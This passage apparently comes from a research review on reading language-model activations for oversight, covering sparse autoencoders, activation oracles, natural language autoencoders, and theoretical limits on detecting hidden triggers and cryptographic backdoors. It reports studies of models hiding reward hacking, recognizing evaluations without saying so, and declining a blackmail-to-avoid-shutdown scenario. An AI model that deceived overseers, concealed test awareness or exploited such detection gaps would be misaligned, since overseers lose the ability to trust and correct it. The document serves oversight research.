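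Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while holding parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on k-sparse probing, almost as well as fully trained SAEs at 0.72. Finding a few features that predict a label is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured the model's own concepts.

### Finding what nobody looked for

These comparisons give the probe its labels in advance. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for has no labels, and this is the best argument for SAEs. (It also applies to natural language autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a written description.)

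SAE features can expose flaws in a dataset. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed the data and doubt that they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone. The cleaner data also helped the linear probe that later outperformed the SAE.

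Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset of ChatGPT and human writing, a feature that fired mostly on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a period. Another feature's predictions conflicted with labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from about 25% of the original labels. On the mislabeled sentences, this single feature was more accurate than logistic regression.

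But the team could find both problems without an SAE. When they ran the logistic regression probe for ChatGPT's writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. The grammar probe marked some sentences as ungrammatical that were labeled grammatical, and many of those labels were wrong. An SAE can still separate several cues that a probe would combine into one score, and public websites already describe many SAE features.

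All three discoveries were about datasets that someone had already labeled, so they don't show that SAEs can find an unsuspected trait in a model. A readable feature may not even reflect anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for transformers with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained transformers. Random networks also encode their input, so an SAE can find readable patterns that come from the text. SAEs are a reasonable source of hypotheses about a model, but the overseer has to test each hypothesis by other means.

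### When no feature matches

When an overseer searches an SAE's dictionary for a concept, such as a hidden goal, and finds nothing, what the failed search shows depends on how likely an important concept is to have a feature at all. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes this from the probability that a feature is relevant when it fires, which is the concern of most SAE evaluations.

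We can use the boroughs to estimate roughly how much an overseer learns from a failed search. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model represents the concept. Suppose also that the dictionary has features for 60% of the concepts the model represents and for none of the others. A failed search then lowers the probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or 29%. If the dictionary covers only 8% of concepts, as in the artificial data with rare directions, the probability falls only to 48%. For a rare concept, such as a goal the model seldom acts on, the lower coverage is probably more realistic.

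The search may also fail because the particular dictionary lacks the feature or describes it wrongly. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, for a small arithmetic transformer, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while dictionaries trained from different random starts kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. A dictionary whose reconstruction has stopped improving may therefore lack a feature that another run would have found. In Kantamneni's experiments, a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

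If the overseer can get labels for a concept, probes can help explain why no SAE feature matches it. When a linear probe succeeds on the raw activations but not on the SAE's reconstructions, the SAE has probably discarded information the probe used. When the probe succeeds on both but no single feature works, the concept is probably spread over several features or absorbed by more specific ones. Without labels, the overseer can't run these checks, and a failed search shows only that nobody found a matching feature in that dictionary.

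## What can a language model read from another model's activations?

An activation-reading language model outputs ordinary text, unlike a linear probe or an SAE, so an overseer can ask it about things that nobody has labeled. Some of these readers answer specific questions. Others, called natural language autoencoders, describe an activation without being given a question.

### Turning activations into a prompt

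The first layer of a transformer can process any vectors of the right length, so a language model can take activations as input. Researchers put placeholder tokens in the prompt of one model, the reader, and replace the tokens' vectors with activations recorded from the model under study, the target. The prompt then continues with a question, such as "What is the model's goal?" The reader is usually a copy of the target, so the lengths match.

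An untrained copy of a model reads the model's activations unreliably, because activations from a middle layer don't resemble the vectors that a first layer normally receives. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained the copy to read them. They took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inserted them into the copy's first layer, so all of its layers could process them.

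This training needs questions about activations with known answers. Pan and colleagues created them by putting an instruction in front of an ordinary message. A prompt might tell the target to imagine it is a pirate and then ask what color the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions about how the assistant would behave, with answers such as "It would speak like a pirate." The full dataset had 16,732 examples. In some of them, the reader received activations for the user's message but not for the instruction, so it couldn't copy the instruction's words. It could still learn about the instruction, because attention had carried some of that information into the message's tokens.

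The trained reader could uncover hidden instructions. In one test, a hidden prompt told the target to pretend to be a scientist. The reader received only activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 saw the visible conversation, including the target's replies. The reader's answers identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4's did. On an easier list that also included politicians and fictional characters, the lead was 2.7 points. In one conversation, the target wrote about a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The reader replied that the assistant was famous for developing information theory, which points to Shannon.

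Pan and colleagues also tested factual recall. Given activations for a phrase like "players such as LeBron James", the reader had to name the player's sport. Its accuracy averaged 70% across six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes trained separately on each kind.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained Activation Oracles to answer arbitrary questions about a model's activations. They used the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, and a task that needs no human labels. In that task, the oracle receives activations from some point in a text and has to write the words that came before or after it, so any text can provide examples.

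The team tested oracles on models that had learned secrets through finetuning. One target had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle received the target's activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, along with the question "What is the secret word?" In another test, the oracle received only the difference between a model's activations before and after finetuning and was asked to describe what had changed. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in three of four such audits. In the fourth, prompting tricks could get the target to reveal its secret directly. The team had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, before finetuning added the secrets.

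Scale seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues found that more data and more varied tasks improved oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. When Pan and colleagues enlarged the target and reader together from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the reader's errors on new questions fell. Later recipes also give the reader more of the target's activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe from Choi and colleagues that takes activations from every layer of the target and inserts them at the corresponding layers of the reader, a Qwen3.6-27B model. More than a third of the reader's training examples ask about the user.

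Some users have found activation oracles less useful. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the oracles gave some signal on tasks similar to their training data but had little practical value on safety tasks, and that it was very difficult to tell how well they worked. *Building better activation oracles* reports that improving the training data and supplying activations from more layers made the oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

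### Natural language autoencoders

A question-answering reader helps only if the overseer thinks of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method Anthropic developed that doesn't need one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall plan as an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. One language model, the verbalizer (AV), turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor (AR), turns z back into a vector. Training minimizes the average of

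loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z = AV(h)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. For each activation, it writes several descriptions and receives a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor can reproduce the activation more accurately.

The two models produce nonsense if they start as plain copies of the target, so both first get a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be considering at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses. After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80% for the NLAs in the paper.

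Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

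The audit also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use and may not mention its suspicion. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

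To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted the model as aware of testing if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions (2 of 50 transcripts), and both of those transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Noqta (2026) reports rates of about 16% for a test involving destructive code, 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

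These rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. They depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. Fifty tokens also covered little of each long response, so across the whole blackmail evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did.

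In a second audit, an AI agent had to find the root cause of a model's odd behavior, which the researchers already knew. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to Noqta, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. The NLA agents could succeed without access to the target model's training data. An SAE trained on the same general text as the NLA gave no reliable benefit.

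### Three sources of a correct answer

One trained language model can replace many probes, since the question determines what it looks for. But it also uses its own knowledge of the world, so its answers may include inferences the target model never made. Karvonen and colleagues imagine a target that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle reading the target's activations might infer this from the same facts. Expressive probes raise the same problem, but a language model can infer far more.

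A correct answer might reflect something the target represents. The reader could also have recovered the input text from the activations and inferred the answer from that text, or predicted the answer from the question alone.

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these readers reveal anything beyond the input. The paper defines privileged information as information accessible only from the target's internal states. It first repeats the factual-recall test with a new baseline, the same kind of language model given the text and the question but no activations.

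| Target | LatentQA reader | Untrained reader (Patchscopes) | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The text-only model performed at least as well as the trained reader. LatentQA's large lead over linear probes on this test may therefore show only that a language model contains more information about athletes and currencies than a linear probe does.

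Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations and passed the rebuilt text to a language model that had no access to the activations. On four of the six kinds of fact, this method was at least as accurate as the LatentQA reader. This shows that recovering the text would be enough for much of the reader's success, though it doesn't prove that the reader works this way.

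The team finetuned targets on biographies of people who don't exist, to separate the target's knowledge from the reader's. In the first version, each person's traits fit the associations of their name. The LatentQA reader named the person's country correctly 72% of the time, but a model that had never seen the biographies got 36% right from the question alone. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the traits among the people. The reader's accuracy was 8% or less for favorite foods, drinks, music, sports and games, and its answers fit the original pairings better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In the third version, the names and traits were both made up, and the reader got every question wrong.

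The reader still scored zero on made-up names and traits after the team finetuned it on biographies of that kind. A linear probe on the target's activations was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some of the information, and a much simpler reader could extract it. A language model can presumably imitate a linear probe, so this looks like a selection failure.

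The secret-word audit gives better evidence of privileged information. The target never states the word, so the oracle can't recover it from the text. The oracle comes from a model that never learned the secret, so it could produce the word from its own weights only by a lucky guess.

The audit of the altered Haiku model is harder to interpret because its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, whose weights already contained information about the fictional Oxford study. When a description named the study, the name might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An investigator can use the name as a lead either way, but it isn't good evidence of what that activation encoded.

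An oracle can also perform worse when it is made from a copy of the audited model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with two OLMo-2 models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. An oracle made from either model tended to miss that model's fixation but caught the other's. The same pattern appeared in 20 models with secret words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also studies these blind spots, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. An overseer would do better with an oracle made from an earlier, trusted version of the audited model, but a new model may not have one.

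### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

NLAs have an additional problem, because their training rewards descriptions for helping the reconstructor and never checks whether they are true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes between descriptions' ability to *identify* their activation, so that someone could pick it out of a group, and their ability to *discriminate* between true and false statements about it, which is what an overseer needs.

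Denamganaï tested one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 40 conversations. Having people judge every description would have taken too long, so Denamganaï used the reconstructor instead. It turned each candidate description into a vector, and the description whose vector had the smaller angle to the real activation was rated better. This method should favor the NLA, since the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and a human overseer could never compare a description with the activation directly.

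In the identification test, the verbalizer's description of an activation was compared with eight descriptions from other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. In the discrimination test, it was compared with copies of itself in which another language model had changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

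The changes hadn't made the descriptions unreadable. When Denamganaï used an altered description to pick its activation out of all 40, it succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. The reconstructor just barely responded to the false claim. Its vectors were already about 22 degrees away from the real activations. Changing one token moved them by 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is close enough for small angles, the error should grow to

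√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The measured increase in error for false rivals was also 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

This result is unsurprising given the training objective. The loss compares a description with one activation, not with competing descriptions of that activation, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for ruling out false alternatives. Two descriptions that differ by one word will usually produce similar vectors, whichever is true.

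The loss also doesn't require words to keep their usual meanings. Let σ be any reversible way of rewriting descriptions, such as swapping "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the loss, but every statement about trademarks is now false. Only the warm start and a penalty on unusual text discourage such codes.

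*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the importance of the warm start by training an NLA on initial examples that were deliberately false. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims also fell, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. Training did remove useless text. When the warm-start descriptions all ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps, because a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information. A false statement can still help the reconstructor if it varies with the activation.

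These low plausibility rates also make Denamganaï's result harder to interpret, because it assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. If the original claim was already false, changing it doesn't give the reconstructor a choice between truth and falsehood, and we would expect a score near 50%. The study also covers only one NLA, for a fairly small model. It tests only claims that the conversation can settle, so it doesn't establish how well NLAs describe what a model plans or intends. Someone reading the transcript might get every comparison right, but Denamganaï didn't run that control. Testing claims about plans would require knowing which are true, and distinguishing a true report from a merely plausible one is the central problem in eliciting latent knowledge.

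### How the developers check descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs often invent details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. The developers advise overseers to read for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens, which are more often true. They also found that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. All these checks used claims about the input text, so it is unknown whether they work for claims about the model's reasoning.

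The verbalizer's descriptions seem to convey information mostly through the ordinary meanings of their words rather than through a private code shared with the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced reconstruction quality. Denamganaï likewise found that having an outside model reword a description typically did only 2% as much damage as substituting one from another conversation, while shuffling its words did 15% as much.

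The developers prefer to confirm important findings by other methods. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this.

They also edit descriptions to see whether the target's behavior changes. In one prompt, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation in the system prompt, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the target's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This shows that the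 reconstructor can turn those words into a vector that affects the target in the expected way. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because adding a vector can create a state that wasn't already there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend unprompted descriptions by arguing that a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer to an oracle, while a verbalizer has no such cue. They also suspect that because a verbalizer sees only one activation, it is less able to draw new conclusions than a model that can reread the whole conversation. The scores of their own question-answering readers shifted by about 10% when they reworded a question.

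### Controls for the source of an answer

Each alternative explanation for a correct answer calls for its own control.

| Possible source | Control |
|---|---|
| The input text | Give the same reader the text and the question without any activations |
| The reader's own knowledge | Make the reader from a version of the target that never learned the fact |
| The wording of the question | Ask the same question about unrelated activations, and reverse the order of the options |

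*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses part of the last control. It asks an oracle whether the target believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", repeats the question with the two words swapped, and averages the results. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree is another possible safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the answers come from the activations, since a reader that relies on its own knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time. Asking the reader how sure it is may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that the confidence oracles state in words can fail to reflect the uncertainty in their own activations.

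Denamganaï proposes a more decisive control, in which researchers steer the target in two different directions while it processes the same transcript, so that only its internal state differs. A reader given only the transcript can't do better than chance at telling the two cases apart, so any reader that does better must be using the activations. The researchers would also have to confirm independently that the steering produced the intended state, for example by checking how the target continues the conversation.

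The evidence on evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 only partly meets this standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real conversations. They also rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the NLA's awareness rate stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations. Both comparisons changed the text, and some descriptions mentioned a benchmark by name, so the verbalizer itself might have recognized the test. In a third experiment, they kept the prompts fixed and steered the model toward or away from representing its situation as a test. The awareness rate rose and fell accordingly, which is good evidence that the verbalizer can detect this state in the model, but doesn't show how many of the original descriptions reflected it.

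## Could a model hold information that no feasible reader can extract?

If a reader predicts a property well on new cases, the property is extractable. A reader's failure is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues note, low probe accuracy can mean either that the activations lack the property or that the probe isn't expressive enough. To show that a family of readers can't extract the property, an overseer would have to rule out every reader in the family, not just the ones tested. Even then, a reader from a larger family might succeed, as the exclusive-or example showed for linear probes.

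An overseer might hope to keep enlarging the family until some reader succeeds. Cryptography gives reasons to doubt that this always works.

### Information that looks random

A secure encryption scheme turns a message into text that looks random to every efficient program without the key. A program is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Trying every key isn't efficient. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10^41 times the age of the universe to try them all.

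Activations can therefore encode information that nobody can read. Suppose a user pastes a long encrypted email into a chatbot. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, so a reader that could try every key would recover the email from the activations. Neither the overseer nor the model can try that many keys.

Small neural networks can also compute functions that are hard to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a result about networks with two layers of threshold units, where each unit's output depends on which side of a plane its input lies. If certain geometric problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can learn from examples to predict the output of every such network. The result makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed, so it doesn't imply that the networks people use in practice are hard to learn.

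In both cases a good reader exists, and the difficulty is finding it. A program with the right key written into it could decrypt the email quickly. For any fixed key, the family of all efficient programs includes that program, so the V-information relative to that family is high. The overseer faces an extreme selection failure, because no feasible amount of data or computing would lead them to that program.

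### The model's own later layers

There is a strong argument that information can't stay hidden in this way if the model uses it. The layers after any given layer compute the model's output only from that layer's activations for every token. If the output changes with a property, those later layers already respond to that property, and an overseer with a copy of the model can run them and predict the property from the output. This reader is no larger than the later layers plus a step that translates outputs into predictions. A model could act on the encrypted email only by decrypting it, and its weights would then have to contain the key in some form.

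The model that always answered YES to logic questions illustrates the argument, since its output scores still ranked most valid conclusions above invalid ones.

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to single components of a model. They argue that a probe should have the same architecture as the component whose access to information it measures. They built a probe with the design of an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and used it to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT's activations, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. A more constrained version, similar to earlier probes for grammar, extracted at most 23.

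A component can't use more information than the best reader with the same architecture could extract. If an overseer could show that no such reader can extract a property, that would prove the component doesn't use it. If a reader can extract it, the component might use all of that information, some of it or none. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of BERT's own trained attention heads produced patterns closely resembling grammatical trees, although several heads might do so in combination.

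### What the later layers don't reveal

A model's output can depend on a property without revealing it. Suppose a model outputs the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, a and b. Flipping a always flips the output, but the output alone gives no information about a, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is. An overseer who knows b can work out a from the output. Otherwise, the overseer has to find where the later layers use a. A real model's output depends on many properties, and nothing marks which part of the computation corresponds to the property the overseer cares about.

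The property may also affect the model's output only in other contexts. A model might represent a user's age throughout a conversation but use it only when the user asks about alcohol. Until then, running the later layers reveals nothing about age, although a probe might find it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that earlier probing research found information in the residual stream that is not in the model's next-token predictions.

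*Attention Deficits in Language Models* gives a rough measure of this difference. It estimates from the model's accuracy that the model's answers used at least 0.65 bits of information about the correct value. The same formula gives about 3.3 bits for a linear probe on the final layer, but the paper treats this figure as a guide rather than a bound because the probe's accuracy comes only from trials that the model got wrong.

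Information that has no effect on a model's current outputs might still affect how the model responds to further training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that research on whether models use information usually looks only at current outputs. It instead examines what a network does next when someone perturbs its training.

### Knowledge in the weights

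A model's weights can also store knowledge that doesn't reach the activations on a given input. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

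GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer without thinking first. Letting models think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Calderon and colleagues measured answers, not activations, so their results don't show where recall failed. A fact missing from an answer may never have reached the activations, or it may have been there without affecting the answer. In the first case, an activation reader could produce the fact only from its own knowledge, and the overseer would have to run the model on a different input to get the fact into the activations.

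Training a model to forget something may not remove it from the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several methods on knowledge from pretraining. When a method left the model's other abilities intact, an attack designed to recover hidden knowledge restored at least 88% of the original accuracy.

Information in the weights does sometimes affect activations on unrelated input, as with the model whose fondness for cats was detectable on random web text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that such traces are a form of overfitting. Removing them made the models worse on their finetuning data and better on unrelated text. An overseer shouldn't expect all knowledge in the weights to leave similar traces.

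### A theorem about pseudorandom triggers

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that no efficient probe can detect certain hidden behaviors. Its theorem concerns a model that misbehaves on a secret half of its possible inputs, selected by a pseudorandom function. Such a function is easy to compute with its secret key, but without the key, no efficient program can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. According to the theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict with accuracy meaningfully above 50% whether a new input belongs to the secret half.

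The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor could reach 60% accuracy. We could train it on labeled examples from a black box that contains either the pseudorandom function or a record of real coin tosses, then test it on new inputs. If the box contains coin tosses, its expected accuracy is no better than 50%. A score near 60% would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from coin tosses, which by assumption no efficient program can do.

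Haralambiev extends the result to probes by treating a probe as the second step of an algorithm that first computes the activations from the input. If both steps run in polynomial time, so does the whole algorithm, and the theorem seems to apply.

The following objection to this step is original analysis, not a published result. The theorem covers only algorithms that lack the key. A model that acts on the trigger has to compute it, so its weights contain the key in some form, and its later activations depend on the key. Someone with access only to the black box couldn't compute those activations. A probe on them therefore reads the output of a program that has the key, a case the proof doesn't cover.

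The conclusion about probes is false at the final layer. Suppose the model starts its normal replies with "Sure" and its hostile replies with "No", choosing whichever token scores higher. The output layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the final activations. Subtracting the weights for "Sure" from those for "No" gives a linear probe whose score is positive exactly when the trigger is present. More generally, Haralambiev assumes that an efficient test can tell whether the model has behaved safely, so an overseer can run the rest of the model and apply that test.

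The conclusion does hold for activations that don't depend on the key, such as those in layers before the model starts evaluating the trigger. A probe on those activations couldn't predict the misbehavior.

In an appendix, Haralambiev acknowledges part of the gap. The proof treats the trigger as a black box, and Haralambiev only conjectures that the result also holds for overseers who can inspect the weights. Even if the weights were impossible to understand, the claim about the final layer would still fail, because the overseer can read the model's choice there without knowing how the model made it.

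The trigger in Haralambiev's experiments was any question about losing weight, which is easy to recognize, so the experiments don't test the theorem. They concern models that sincerely believe a falsehood, which is a separate problem for detecting deception.

### The backdoor game

An overseer who can't tell a bad output from a good one faces a harder problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it through the example of backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions from a known class F that answer 0 or 1:

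1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on x* but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

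The defender gets a full description of the function and can inspect every step of its computation. Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

Running f* to the end doesn't solve the defender's problem. Its answer is the exclusive-or of f's answer and a bit marking whether the two functions disagree on that input. The answer depends on the backdoor but reveals it only to someone who already knows what f would have answered.

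If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. (For linear classifiers on 4,096 numbers, without a constant term, it is 4,096.) Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

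The defender's winning strategy is to train a new function on random examples of the suspect function's answers, then run it on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and reports a backdoor if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε, the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, is one in ten million. In the proof, each new function is trained on about two million examples, so there is at most a 20% chance that any of those examples shows the backdoored behavior. Most of the new functions therefore give the answer the original function would have given. With enough repetitions, the defender provably wins about 99.85% of the time.

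### Defending without learning

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

The converse is false, at least in a setting where all programs can consult a shared random function. One counterexample is a large class of functions whose answers are all random. No efficient algorithm can learn one of them from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to choose. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker can make an exception for one input. The defender then wins by checking whether the function's description contains an exception for the suspect input.

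Decision trees are a more natural example of a class where defense is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf, meaning one that takes many checks to reach.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf of depth p in the original tree and one of depth q in the backdoored tree. Every input that matches both paths gets different answers from the two trees. The paths fix at most p + q bits, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(p+q) of inputs. If ε is 2^−60, then p + q must be at least 60, so at least one of the two leaves has depth 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches such a deep leaf less than once in a million times. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree,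 and the defender can detect it by running the tree once.

This defense is *mechanistic*, meaning it uses how the function computed its answer. Such defenses can be difficult to design. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which every gate's inputs look fairly ordinary even on the trigger, so checking for unusual gate inputs would miss the trigger. The trigger does produce a very rare pattern in an equivalent version of the formula, so a defender might detect the trigger by rewriting the formula first.

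Christiano and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) so that no polynomial-time defender can detect the backdoor meaningfully better than by guessing. The defender can see every gate and its value on the suspect input, which is like having all of a network's weights and activations. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so in principle a model could act on information that no efficient reader could find. Christiano and colleagues left open whether efficient defense is possible for shallow circuits.

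### Could training produce such a model?

The result for circuits relies on an attacker who designs the function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can only add labeled examples to a model's training data. If training on those examples installs the trigger, the training procedure has learned to recognize the trigger from them. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a trigger that no efficient procedure can learn.

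Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models recognized it in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Another trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, which is much harder to learn. Accuracy on new lists stayed at about 50% for both sides. The attackers' models correctly classified 82% to 87% of their training examples, but only because they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

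These defenders finetuned whole language models, so the results don't show that a linear probe would be enough. They also needed labeled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. Defenders who used an existing method to find triggers needed more examples as the number of strings grew. With ten strings, most runs fell short of 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, and cryptographic backdoors made this way exist.

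Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as their undetectable backdoor. But a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how most networks work.

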